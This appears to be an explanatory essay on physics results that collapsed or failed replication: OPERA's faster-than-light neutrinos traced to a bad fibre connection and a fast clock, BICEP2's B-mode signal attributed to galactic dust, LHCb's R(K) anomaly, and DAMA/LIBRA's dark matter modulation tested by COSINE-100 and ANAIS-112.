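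The clocks at the two laboratories also had to agree to within a few nanoseconds, but the standard GPS receivers were accurate only to about 100 nanoseconds. In 2008 OPERA and CERN installed matching GPS receivers and caesium atomic clocks at both ends. The receivers observed the same satellites at the same time, so that errors in the satellites' signals would largely cancel. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated this link, and its German counterpart checked it in 2011.

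GPS signals do not reach a detector deep under a mountain, so equipment on the surface at Gran Sasso sent a pulse of light down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre every millisecond. A converter at the far end turned the light into an electrical signal for OPERA's master clock. This clock kept time between signals with its own oscillator and passed the time to the detector, whose counters restarted every 0.6 seconds. The signal took about 41,000 nanoseconds to get from the surface to the master clock, and the team corrected for this delay.

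### The six-sigma result

The team did the analysis blind. Until it had finished all the calibrations, it deliberately used incomplete settings from 2006, which made the neutrinos appear a meaningless 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. It then applied the final corrections, which removed 987.8 nanoseconds and left

δt = 60.7 ± 6.9 (statistical) ± 7.4 (systematic) nanoseconds

The two uncertainties combine to about 10 nanoseconds, which gives the result a significance of six sigma. Working blind kept the analysts from biasing the result towards an answer they wanted, but it could not protect against an error in one of the final corrections.

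The systematic uncertainty covered twelve possible sources of error. The largest, at 5 nanoseconds, was the response of the proton sensor at CERN. The team put the uncertainty in the fibre's delay at 1 nanosecond because two methods of measuring the delay had given the same answer.

The team also looked for errors by comparing subsets of the data. Within the uncertainties, the neutrinos arrived equally early by day and by night, in summer and in other seasons, and at low and high energies. These comparisons might have revealed an error that varied with temperature, but not a constant delay, which would have affected every subset equally.

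Adam and colleagues wrote that they could not explain the effect with any known systematic uncertainty, and they offered no theoretical interpretation. The collaboration had voted to make the result public, although some senior members declined to sign the paper.

### The short-pulse test

The statistical comparison was an obvious place to look for a mistake. For example, if protons late in a pulse had produced fewer detectable neutrinos than early ones, the two distributions would have had different shapes and the best-fitting δt could have been wrong.

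To rule this out, CERN sent much shorter pulses from 22 October to 6 November 2011. Each lasted about 3 nanoseconds, with 524 nanoseconds between pulses, so the team could match every neutrino to the pulse that produced it. The beam was about 60 times less intense than usual, and only 20 neutrino events passed the selection. On average, they arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early.

The team added this short-pulse test to its paper in November, along with a revised main result of 57.8 nanoseconds and a significance of 6.2 sigma. The test was strong evidence that the statistical method worked but almost no evidence that the clocks did, because the short pulses relied on the same GPS link, fibre and master clock as the long ones. A fault in any of these would have shifted both results, so their agreement did little to raise the limit that possible undetected errors placed on confidence in the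 claim.

### Would such neutrinos have kept their energy?

Physicists already had evidence against the claim, and it did not depend on OPERA's clocks. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years earlier. Those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so the effect might have existed only at high energies. But OPERA saw no clear difference in speed between neutrinos averaging 14 GeV and those averaging 43 GeV.

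Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, raised another objection within about a week of the announcement. A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does gives off a glow called Cherenkov radiation. Neutrinos have no electric charge, but the weak force acts on them, and a neutrino moving faster than light could use some of its energy to create an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. Conservation of energy and momentum forbids this for ordinary neutrinos in empty space.

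Cohen and Glashow calculated that a neutrino of energy E would lose energy at a rate proportional to E⁶ε³, where ε = v²/c² − 1. OPERA's result implied an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A neutrino that left CERN with energy E₀ would then reach Gran Sasso with an energy E given by

1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

where E_T is about 12.5 GeV. Because the loss rises so steeply with energy, E can never exceed E_T. A neutrino that started with 40 GeV would arrive with just under 12.5. Yet about half of the neutrinos whose energies OPERA had measured were above 20 GeV, so OPERA's own data contradicted its result.

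ICARUS, a neighbouring detector in the same beam, provided a more detailed test. It held 760 tonnes of liquid argon and recorded three-dimensional images of particle tracks. In *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011) simulated the individual emissions, each of which would remove about three-quarters of a neutrino's energy on average. They compared the simulation with the ICARUS data.

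| | Observed | Expected at light speed | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino interactions that produced a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Those that deposited more than 25 GeV | 25 | 18 | Essentially none |
| Electron–positron pairs from the beam | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

From the absence of pairs, the team concluded that ε was below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at 90% confidence, 2,000 times smaller than OPERA's value.

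This argument assumes that faster-than-light neutrinos would conserve energy and momentum in the usual way, and that their excess speed would vary only slowly with energy. *Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited*, a theory paper from December 2011, showed that one type of model could avoid Cohen and Glashow's limit. Their argument was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that OPERA had made a mistake, and it gave no clue to where the mistake was.

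### The fibre and the clock

In December 2011 OPERA's physicists measured the fibre's delay again and found it about 73 nanoseconds longer than the value they had been using. The fibre was not properly plugged in at the master clock, so less light reached the converter, which took longer to respond. The master clock received each signal 73 nanoseconds later than the team assumed and ran behind by that amount, so every neutrino's time stamp was 73 nanoseconds too early.

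The second fault was in the master clock's oscillator, which gained 124 nanoseconds every second. The detector's counters restarted every 0.6 seconds, and the error in a neutrino's time stamp grew from almost zero at the start of each cycle to about 74 nanoseconds at the end. These late time stamps made neutrinos appear slower and hid part of the effect of the bad connection.

Correcting both faults reduced OPERA's main result from 57.8 to 6.5 nanoseconds, a change of 51.3. The fibre fault accounted for 73.2 nanoseconds, so the clock fault must have contributed about 22 in the opposite direction. OPERA would have reported neutrinos arriving about 80 nanoseconds early with only the fibre fault, and about 15 nanoseconds late with only the clock fault.

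| Faults present | Apparent arrival compared with light |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6.5 ns early |
| Fibre only | About 80 ns early |
| Clock only | About 15 ns late |
| Both | 57.8 ns early |

Commissariat (2012), in *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*, suggests that the fibre fault alone might have produced a number too large to believe, whereas the combination was almost believable. The combined figure looked believable in the sense that it implied a speed about 24 parts per million above that of light, compatible with the MINOS result of 51 ± 29 and below the limit of 40 from earlier accelerator experiments. But 80 nanoseconds would have meant 33 parts per million, which is also consistent with both. The team probably would not have reacted very differently to the larger number.

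If the clock had been the only fault, the team might never have noticed it. The neutrinos would have seemed 15 nanoseconds late, only about 1.4 sigma from the arrival time expected at the speed of light, and the team would probably have published this as agreement with relativity. Physicists look much harder for errors when a result is surprising, so an error that leads to the expected answer can go unnoticed for years.

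The fibre's calibration was probably correct when the team made it. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) dates the original delay measurements to 2006 and 2007, while the neutrino data came from 2009 to 2011. The team had been more careful with other parts of the system. For example, it had measured one of the delays at CERN three times in two years and had arranged the recent check of the GPS link. For the fibre, the team relied on an old value, and the error was 73 times the uncertainty it had quoted.

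A more cautious estimate of the systematic uncertainty would not have eliminated the apparent discrepancy with the speed of light. If the team had doubled the total systematic uncertainty from 7.4 to 14.8 nanoseconds, the September result would still have had a significance of 3.7 sigma.

### Muons that crossed two detectors

The connection was bad in December 2011, but this did not prove that it had been bad while OPERA was collecting its data, since someone could have disturbed it later. The physicist Matt Strassler counted this among his main worries about the explanation. *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?* (Strassler, 2012) describes how a second detector removed this worry.

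The LVD detector stands about 160 metres from OPERA and is designed to detect neutrinos from collapsing stars. Both detectors also record muons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Most of these muons come from above, but the mountain is unusually thin in the direction of the town of Teramo. About once every four days, a muon came through the rock almost horizontally and crossed OPERA and then LVD.

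Agafonova and colleagues found 306 of these muons in data from August 2007 to March 2012. The muons travel at almost the speed of light, so the time between the two detections should have stayed the same from year to year. The check did not involve the neutrino beam, the clocks at CERN or the 730-kilometre distance.

After a correction for the fast clock, the average time between detections was 668 ± 4 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, and 595 ± 8 nanoseconds in the earlier and later data combined. The difference of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds is about eight sigma. LVD's three internal clocks stayed synchronized throughout, which indicated that the change was in OPERA. The clock fault also appeared independently in the muon data, as a drift of 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second.

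The close match with the fibre's 73 nanoseconds is partly luck. Muons from May to August 2008 gave an intermediate average of 628 nanoseconds, perhaps because the fault began then, but the analysis counted them as normal. Leaving them out raises the shift to about 92 ± 9 nanoseconds, two sigma more than the direct measurement of the fibre. The sample from after the repair is also only nine muons. Still, the yearly averages from late 2008 to 2011 all lie within 3 nanoseconds of one another, so a stable delay was present throughout the neutrino measurement.

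On the day two of OPERA's leaders resigned, Strassler asked why nobody had made this check before the announcement. The check needed no new equipment, and by the end of 2010 the two detectors had already recorded 190 of the 306 muons, 55 from before September 2008 and 135 from after. Those were enough to reveal a shift of about 70 nanoseconds. But the two teams had originally compared their data to study large cosmic-ray showers, not to test OPERA's clock.

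### Repeating a measurement and checking it independently

ICARUS had also timed neutrinos from the short pulses of autumn 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported only seven events, which arrived 0.3 ± 4.9 (statistical) ± 9.0 (systematic) nanoseconds early. This result is consistent with the speed of light and far from OPERA's.

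ICARUS used the same proton timing at CERN and the same GPS link as OPERA, but it had its own detector electronics and its own connection to the surface, whose delay the team measured in December 2011. The disagreement between their results therefore suggested a fault in the equipment that only OPERA used, which is where both faults were. If the error had been in the GPS link, ICARUS would also have found neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, and many people would have taken this as independent confirmation.

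How much a second measurement adds depends on what it shares with the first.

| Check | What it shared with OPERA's original measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA with short pulses | The whole timing system and the detector | 62.1 ns early |
| ICARUS with short pulses | Proton timing and GPS link | 0.3 ns early |
| Muons through OPERA and LVD | OPERA's fibre, clock and detector | 73 ns shift in OPERA's timing |
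| ICARUS energy measurements | The neutrino beam | No sign of energy loss |

OPERA's 20 short-pulse events gave a more precise measurement than ICARUS's seven, but of the two sets, only the ICARUS events could reveal the bad connection, because ICARUS did not use OPERA's suspect equipment. The muon check instead kept that equipment and changed nearly everything else.

Choosing the right check is hard before anyone knows where the fault is. According to Physics World, some OPERA members had wanted two further tests. One was a separate statistical comparison of the protons and neutrinos, which would have missed both faults. The other was a second set of arrival times, based on the electric charge that particles produced in the detector instead of the light. These times would have contained the same errors because they also depended on the master clock. However, this test required a painstaking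 measurement of the cables, during which someone might have found the bad connection by chance.

The final version of OPERA's paper, from July 2012, gives a corrected result of 6.5 ± 7.4 (statistical) nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of about 8 nanoseconds. This is about 0.6 sigma from the arrival time expected at the speed of light. The same corrections changed the short-pulse result from 62.1 nanoseconds early to 1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds late.

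In May 2012 CERN sent another two weeks of short neutrino pulses to Gran Sasso, where four experiments prepared to time them. Extra GPS receivers and a new system for monitoring delays along the fibres let them test parts of the GPS link that ICARUS had used without testing the year before. Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues (2012), in *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, recorded 25 events and found a difference of 0.10 ± 0.67 (statistical) ± 2.39 (systematic) nanoseconds between the travel times of neutrinos and light.

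OPERA's own repeat of the measurement gave 0.6 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 3.0 (systematic) nanoseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) report in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that they had installed a faster converter for this run, one less sensitive to dim light. They also monitored the fibre's delay and the oscillator's frequency, so they would have noticed if either fault had returned.

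## A real signal with the wrong source: BICEP2 and galactic dust

The BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole recorded a real signal, which later instruments confirmed, whereas OPERA's early arrivals disappeared once physicists had corrected the clocks. At a press conference in March 2014, the BICEP2 team attributed the signal to gravitational waves from the early universe, but much of it came from dust in our own galaxy.

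An announcement like this involves two claims, that a signal exists and that it has a particular cause. BICEP2 had more than five sigma of evidence that the signal existed, but less than two sigma that it did not come from dust.

### Inflation, B modes and r

The cosmic microwave background is light released by the hot early universe about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. According to the theory of inflation, the universe had expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second long before then. Inflation would explain why the universe looks so uniform and how the small density differences that grew into galaxies arose. It should also have produced gravitational waves, which are probably too weak for present instruments to detect directly but would have left a faint pattern in the polarization of the background light.

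Light is polarized when its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. Cosmologists map this direction across the sky and separate the map into two kinds of pattern. In E modes, the directions point towards a spot or circle around it, so the pattern looks the same in a mirror. In B modes, they twist like the blades of a pinwheel, and a mirror reverses the twist. Density differences in the early universe could produce only E modes, but gravitational waves could produce both, so cosmologists look for the waves in B modes.

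Galaxies complicate the search because their gravity bends the background light and turns a small part of the E modes into B modes. This effect, called lensing, is strongest at angular scales of about 0.2 degrees, whereas B modes from inflation should peak at about two degrees. BICEP2 concentrated on the larger scales, where lensing is weak.

The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, is the power of the gravitational waves divided by the power of the density differences. If r is 0.20, the waves had a fifth as much power, and if r is zero, there were no waves. A larger r means inflation happened at a higher energy.

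### What the sigma values compared

BICEP2 was a small telescope with a 26-centimetre aperture and 512 detectors. From 2010 to 2012 it observed a patch covering just under 1% of the sky. In *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) reported results on three different questions.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Are there more B modes than lensing alone would produce? | Yes, at 5.2 sigma |
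| If gravitational waves caused the whole excess, how strong were they? | r = 0.20, with r = 0 disfavoured at 7.0 sigma |
| Does the excess vary with frequency as dust does? | Probably not, at 1.7 sigma |

The 5.2 sigma result rejected the null hypothesis that the signal came only from lensing. The rest of the signal could have come from gravitational waves, dust or a fault in the telescope.

The 7.0 sigma comes from a model that contained only lensing and gravitational waves, so any excess over lensing had to be counted as waves. This makes it weaker evidence for gravitational waves than it appears. The estimate of 0.20 also assumes that there was no other source, and any allowance for dust would lower it.

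The team did much more to rule out a fault in the telescope. It divided the data in many ways and found the signal in every part. It also compared its map with one from BICEP1, an earlier telescope that used a different type of detector, and found a common signal at about three sigma. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) reports that the Keck Array, a set of five similar telescopes, confirmed the signal at more than five sigma.

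The Keck telescopes replicated the BICEP2 signal but did not test the explanation for it. They had observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, so they would have recorded the same dust. OPERA's short-pulse test had a similar weakness because it used the same clocks as the original measurement.

### Why one frequency was not enough

In cosmology, a foreground is radiation from a nearer source that can imitate a cosmological signal. Dust in our galaxy produces a foreground because its grains glow faintly, and the galaxy's magnetic field lines them up, which polarizes the glow. The resulting pattern contains both E and B modes. At a single frequency, a B mode from dust looks much like one from inflation, and BICEP2 observed only at 150 GHz.

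After subtracting lensing, the team had measured the sum of two unknown quantities:

P₁₅₀ = G + D

where G is the power from gravitational waves and D is the power from dust. All the power could be G, all of it could be D, or it could be any mixture.

A second frequency makes it possible to separate them. Cosmologists calibrate their maps so that the background light has the same strength at every frequency. Dust, by comparison, gets brighter as the frequency rises, and at 100 GHz it has only about a sixth of the power it has at 150. This gives a second equation:

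P₁₀₀ ≈ G + D/6

An excess produced entirely by gravitational waves would be equally strong at both frequencies, while one produced entirely by dust would mostly vanish at 100 GHz.

BICEP1 had observed the same patch at 100 GHz, but with far less sensitivity. Comparing the two telescopes' maps gave the 1.7 sigma against dust. The team also simulated 500 skies in which the excess was entirely dust, and 45 of them looked at least as unlike dust as the real data did. In the team's fit, the data were about three times as probable under the spectrum of the background light as under the spectrum of dust. For someone who started with even odds, that ratio, called a Bayes factor, would imply about a 75% chance that dust was not the source.

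More observations at 150 GHz would have raised the 5.2 sigma significance without improving this figure. In that respect, dust acted as a systematic uncertainty, although it had nothing to do with the instrument.

### Estimating the dust without a map

The BICEP2 team had considered dust, whereas OPERA had overlooked its loose cable. The team chose its patch of sky because maps of the dust's total brightness showed very little dust there. Earlier studies had predicted, with considerable uncertainty, that foregrounds in such clean regions would produce a signal equivalent to an r of about 0.01 or less.

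The other main foreground is synchrotron radiation, which comes from fast electrons spiralling in magnetic fields. It is much stronger at 23 GHz, where WMAP, an earlier NASA satellite, had mapped polarization. The team compared those maps with its own and found that synchrotron radiation contributed only about 0.001 to r.

No public map of polarized dust existed for the patch, so the team had to use models. Most of these models started from the dust's total brightness and assumed that about 5% of the light was polarized. The published paper tests five such models, and they predict only a fifth to a tenth of the power needed to explain the signal.

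The assumed 5% mattered a great deal because the power rises with the square of the polarized fraction, p. For one of the models, the team gave the approximate formula

r ≈ 0.20 − 13p²

Subtracting the dust lowers r only to about 0.17 if p is 5%, and to about 0.11 if p is 8.5%. At 12 or 13%, dust accounts for the whole signal, leaving none from gravitational waves. The team considered 13% well above the usual assumptions but acknowledged that the public data could not exclude it.

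The first version of the paper included a sixth model, called DDM2, which used maps from Planck, a European satellite that was also measuring the background light. The Planck team had not yet published its polarization data, but it had shown maps of the polarized fraction and direction at a conference in April 2013. The BICEP2 team converted those images back into numbers.

Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, explain why this was risky. The polarized fraction is the polarized brightness divided by the total brightness. In the conference map, the total apparently included the cosmic infrared background, an unpolarized glow from distant galaxies, so the dust's polarized fraction looked too small.

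For example, suppose dust has a total brightness of 100 units, of which 8.5 are polarized. If distant galaxies add 70 unpolarized units, the polarized fraction appears to be 5% instead of 8.5%. Applying 5% to the dust alone would underestimate its polarized power by a factor of about three.

The agreement between the six models was also less reassuring than it seemed. Flauger and colleagues point out that the polarization fraction of about 5% used in the older models matched the conference map, so all six models relied on that map, either directly or as support for the 5% figure. If the true fraction was higher, all six underestimated the polarized emission from dust.

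The BICEP2 team had also looked for the models' dust patterns in its map and found no significant match. That would have been good evidence against dust if the models had predicted the patterns accurately. But Flauger and colleagues compared the models with each other and found that small errors in the models' polarization directions could hide a match even when the dust was there.

### Fitting the signal with dust alone

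Flauger and colleagues then tested whether dust could explain the signal without any gravitational waves. They fitted the data once with waves and no foregrounds, and once with foregrounds and no waves, letting the amount of dust vary freely. The table gives χ² for each fit, which measures how far the model is from the data, so lower values are better.

| Data | Waves, no foregrounds | Foregrounds, no waves |
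|---|---|---|
| 150 GHz, five largest angular scales | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 150 GHz, all nine angular scales | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 and 150 GHz, five largest angular scales | 8.2 | 9.9 |

At 150 GHz, gravitational waves and foregrounds explained the data about equally well. With the 100 GHz data added, the measurements were a little over twice as probable with gravitational waves as with foregrounds, but this preference came from a single data point. The data that had disfavoured r = 0 at seven sigma were therefore compatible with r = 0 once the model included dust.

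They also made several new estimates of the dust's power, including one based on the amount of hydrogen gas in the patch. The estimates agreed with one another but left the power uncertain by about a factor of three. At the low end of that range, gravitational waves could have contributed to the signal, while at the high end dust and lensing could explain all of it.

Mortonson and Seljak (2014), in *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They assumed only that dust power varies with angular scale as Planck had measured elsewhere, and let its amount vary within a wide range. They then combined BICEP2's data with Planck's temperature measurements, which alone limited r to below 0.13 at 95% confidence. The combined data favoured dust without gravitational waves and lowered the limit to 0.11. Even without the temperature data, a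 model with dust and no gravitational waves fitted the BICEP2 signal better than one with r = 0.20 and no dust.

These reanalyses showed that BICEP2's data were not enough to determine whether the signal came from dust. This undermined the claim without proving that dust was the source.

### What the published paper conceded

Both reanalyses were public before BICEP2's paper appeared in a journal in June 2014, and the published version was more cautious. The team removed the DDM2 model because its uncertainty was "unquantifiable". The abstract now said that the models could not exclude "dust emission bright enough to explain the entire excess signal".

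A note at the end discussed new Planck papers on other parts of the sky. The most common polarized fraction there was about 4%, but the fraction reached 20% in some places and tended to be higher where there was less dust. A patch chosen for its low dust brightness could therefore be unusually polarized. The team accepted that the dust in its patch might well be brighter than any of its models predicted.

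But the abstract still gave r = 0.20 and the 7.0 sigma, and the conclusion still described gravitational waves as the explanation the evidence favoured. A reader who noticed only the largest number could easily have missed that dust might account for all of the signal. The title was more accurate because it claimed only the "detection of B-mode polarization", and that claim still holds.

### The Planck measurement and the joint analysis

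Planck could measure the dust much more directly because dust outshines every other polarized source at 353 GHz, Planck's highest frequency for polarization. In *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission*, published that September, Adam, Ade and colleagues (2014) measured the dust emission in BICEP2's patch of sky and calculated how strong it should be at 150 GHz. They also found that no part of the sky was clean enough to search for B modes from inflation without subtracting foregrounds.

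Their estimate for the patch was about 0.013 square microkelvins, with an uncertainty of 0.004. Mortonson and Seljak adjusted this to 0.012 to match the angular scale of their own fit, in which the BICEP2 signal had favoured a dust level of about 0.010. The measured dust was therefore about strong enough to explain the whole excess. When they added the measurement to their analysis, the limit on r fell to 0.09.

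With an uncertainty of about 30%, gravitational waves could still account for some of the signal. Part of the uncertainty came from extrapolating from 353 GHz to 150 GHz, because dust has several hundred times as much power at the higher frequency. Planck's maps of the patch covered frequencies that BICEP2 lacked, but they were also about 20 times noisier than the combined BICEP2 and Keck maps.

The two teams therefore combined their data. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) compared the 150 GHz map with Planck's 353 GHz map point by point. The noise in the two maps is unrelated, so it tends to average out in such a comparison, while a pattern present in both remains. The shared pattern was highly significant, which showed that the 150 GHz map contained a good deal of dust.

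When the teams fitted lensing, dust and gravitational waves together, they found strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. Their upper limit on r was 0.12 at 95% confidence, well below the original estimate of 0.20. The analysis also detected B modes from lensing at 7.0 sigma.

### Current limits on r

The BICEP and Keck telescopes have since added more frequencies, and the limit has fallen steadily. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) lists the later limits.

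| Data | Upper limit on r at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| BICEP1, 2006–2008 | 0.70 |
| Joint analysis with Planck, 2015 | 0.12 |
| BICEP/Keck through 2014, with Planck | 0.09 |
| BICEP/Keck through 2015, with Planck | 0.062 |
| BICEP/Keck through 2018, with Planck and WMAP | 0.036 |

In *Inflation at the End of 2025*, Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025) combined the BICEP/Keck data with newer measurements from other telescopes and obtained r < 0.034. The evidence is hardly stronger than before, because almost all the information about r came from the same BICEP/Keck data. They attribute the small change in the limit to numerical precision and a slightly different assumption about how the strength of the waves varies with scale.

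The BICEP/Keck limit of 0.036 on r was still the standard figure in September 2026, when *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* used it. The limit counts strongly against a family of simple inflation models that predict an r of about 0.05 or more, but it has not refuted inflation, because other versions predict much smaller values.

Random variation in galactic dust still accounts for more than 20% of the uncertainty in the current result, according to *Status of BICEP Array and Integration of the 220/270 GHz Receiver* (Steiger, Ade and colleagues, 2026). The dust pattern also changes visibly between 220 and 270 GHz, so the team cannot simply scale a map from one frequency to another. The team is building a receiver for these two frequencies and preparing an analysis of all its data through 2024. By 2034 it hopes to measure r to within about 0.001,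 nine times more precisely than now.

### Misidentified electrons at LHCb

The B meson anomaly that LHCb superseded in December 2022 came from a similar error inside a detector. LHCb had measured how often these mesons decay into a kaon and two muons, and divided this by how often they decay into a kaon and two electrons. The Standard Model predicts that this ratio, called R(K), is very close to 1. In 2021 LHCb reported 0.846, which was 3.1 sigma below the prediction, and many theorists hoped that an unknown particle was interacting differently with electrons and muons.

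But some of the "electrons" were pions and kaons that the detector had misidentified, which inflated the count of electron decays and lowered the ratio. For the new result, LHCb applied stricter criteria for electrons and used its data to estimate how many misidentified particles remained. R(K) rose to 0.949, about one sigma below 1. With the original criteria, more data would probably have made the anomaly more significant, because misidentified particles would have accumulated along with real electrons.

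## Failed replication: the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter claim

Physicists have argued for more than 25 years about the yearly cycle that DAMA/LIBRA attributes to dark matter, and unlike BICEP2's signal, it still has no accepted explanation. Hardly anyone doubts that the cycle is in the data, but two other experiments using crystals of the same material have not found it.

### Why dark matter should produce a yearly cycle

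Dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's mass and energy, but astronomers have detected it only through its gravity. If it consists of particles, they form a halo, a huge cloud around our galaxy, and some constantly pass through the Earth. Occasionally one might hit an atomic nucleus in a detector and deposit a little energy.

The Sun moves through the halo at more than 200 kilometres a second, and the Earth moves around the Sun at 30. Around 2 June the Earth's motion adds most to the Sun's, so more particles should stream through a detector. Around 2 December it subtracts most. The event rate should therefore follow

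R(t) = R₀ + S cos(2π(t − t₀)/T)

where R₀ is the average rate, S is the amplitude of the cycle, T is one year and t₀ is about 2 June.

A detector may record far more background than dark matter, so a small steady excess is hard to recognise unless the background is known very accurately. A yearly cycle is easier to recognise because few backgrounds peak every June. A dark matter cycle should also appear only at low energies, and only in events that involve a single crystal, because a dark matter particle would almost never interact twice.

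### What DAMA reports

A sodium iodide crystal containing a little thallium gives off a flash of light when a particle deposits energy in it. Sensors called photomultipliers turn the flash into an electrical pulse. The first experiment, DAMA/NaI, used about 100 kilograms of these crystals under Gran Sasso from 1995 to 2002. DAMA/LIBRA followed with 25 crystals weighing about 250 kilograms in total and ran from 2003 to 2024.

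*The dark matter* (Bernabei, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports the team's results up to 2019, covering 22 yearly data sets and an exposure (mass multiplied by time) of 2.86 tonne-years. At energies from 2 to 6 keV, the amplitude is 10.1 ± 0.7 counts per day per tonne of crystal per keV. For the whole detector, this is about ten extra events a day at the peak, on top of roughly 700. The team quotes a significance of 13.7 sigma, which is the amplitude divided by its uncertainty.

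The fitted period is 0.9983 ± 0.0007 years, and the peak comes about ten days before 2 June, with an uncertainty of four days. Both values are about 2.5 sigma from the simplest prediction, and the team considers this difference good agreement.

The team also looked for the cycle where dark matter should not produce one, and found none at higher energies or in events that involved several crystals. This result makes many faults unlikely, since a change in the electronics or the general level of radioactivity should have affected those events too.

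*Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) reports an amplitude of 19.2 ± 3.1 in DAMA/NaI but 9.6 ± 1.3 in the first phase of DAMA/LIBRA. These values differ by about 2.9 sigma. A fluctuation in the smaller, earlier data set could explain the difference, but a dark matter signal should not halve when the team installs new crystals.

DAMA has repeated its measurement many times, but always in the same laboratory and with similar methods. These repeats cannot reveal an error that they all share, and OPERA's test with short pulses had the same limitation.

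### Why null results from other materials did not settle the matter

Detectors made of xenon, germanium and other materials became far more sensitive than DAMA and found no matching signal. But to predict what DAMA's signal would look like in xenon, physicists have to assume the dark matter particle's mass, how it interacts with nuclei, and the distribution of particle speeds in the galaxy's dark matter halo.

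The mass matters because a particle transfers energy most efficiently to a nucleus of similar mass. Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, give the largest energy that a nucleus can receive as

E_max = 2μ²v²/m_N

where v is the particle's speed, m_N is the mass of the nucleus, and μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. A particle about ten times as heavy as a proton can give a sodium nucleus three times as much energy as a xenon nucleus. A collision that is visible in sodium iodide might therefore be too weak to notice in xenon. The interaction might also depend on the spin of the nucleus, or on whether the particle interacts with protons or neutrons.

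Physicists have ruled out most of these possibilities. Xenon experiments are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA to the standard candidates, known as weakly interacting massive particles. Detectors containing fluorine rule out spin-dependent interactions with protons as an explanation, and xenon detectors rule out those with neutrons. The Korean experiment KIMS used caesium iodide to test whether dark matter was hitting the iodine in DAMA's detector, and in 2007 it ruled this out for particles heavier than about 20 protons.

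Theorists could still propose more complicated models. Heikinheimo, Sassi and colleagues (2026), in *DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal*, tried a wide range of interactions and varied the dark matter speeds in the halo and the response of the crystals. They could not reconcile DAMA with three experiments that used other materials. This is strong evidence against dark matter as the cause of the signal, but it applies only to the models they tested.

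Brookhaven National Laboratory's *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter* (2026) describes a particle interaction in the xenon detector LZ that could be a sign of dark matter, although physicists need more data to tell. Even if it is, the standard explanation of DAMA's cycle would still fail, because it would require far more events in xenon.

### COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112

Another sodium iodide experiment can test the claim without any of these assumptions. Whatever dark matter is, it should produce the same cycle in a kilogram of sodium iodide in Italy, Korea or Spain, as long as the crystals respond in the same way.

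COSINE-100 ran in South Korea's Yangyang laboratory from October 2016 to March 2023. It had eight crystals, and the team used five, which together weighed 61.3 kilograms. The crystals sat in 2,200 litres of liquid that also flashes when radiation passes through it, which helped the team recognise background events. ANAIS-112 ran at Canfranc, in the Spanish Pyrenees, from August 2017 to January 2026, with nine crystals weighing 112.5 kilograms in total.

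Both experiments had around three times as much background as DAMA, but DAMA's cycle is large enough for them to detect. The uncertainty in a measured amplitude is roughly

√(2B/(XΔE))

where B is the background rate, X is the exposure and ΔE is the width of the energy range. With six years of ANAIS data, this gives about 2.4 in the units used above, so a cycle with an amplitude of 10 should stand out at about four sigma.

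Shorter runs were inconclusive. *Search for a Dark Matter-Induced Annual Modulation Signal in NaI(Tl)* (2019) reported COSINE-100's first result, an amplitude of 8.3 ± 6.8, which was compatible with both DAMA's modulation and no modulation.

*COSINE-100 Full Dataset Challenges the Annual Modulation Signal of DAMA/LIBRA* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents the full COSINE-100 results. *Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025) gives the six-year ANAIS results. The two teams then published a joint analysis, *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025). The table gives amplitudes in counts per day per tonne per keV. The DAMA values, from data up to 2017, are the ones the teams used for comparison.

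| Experiment | Exposure (kg-years) | 1–6 keV | 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 (1–6 keV); 2,462 (2–6 keV) | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112 combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 1.9 |

At 1–6 keV, the combined amplitude is consistent with zero and excludes DAMA's signal at 4.7 sigma. At 2–6 keV, it is 1.4 sigma above zero and excludes the signal at 3.5 sigma. Both exclusions are far stronger than the 95% confidence that physicists normally require.

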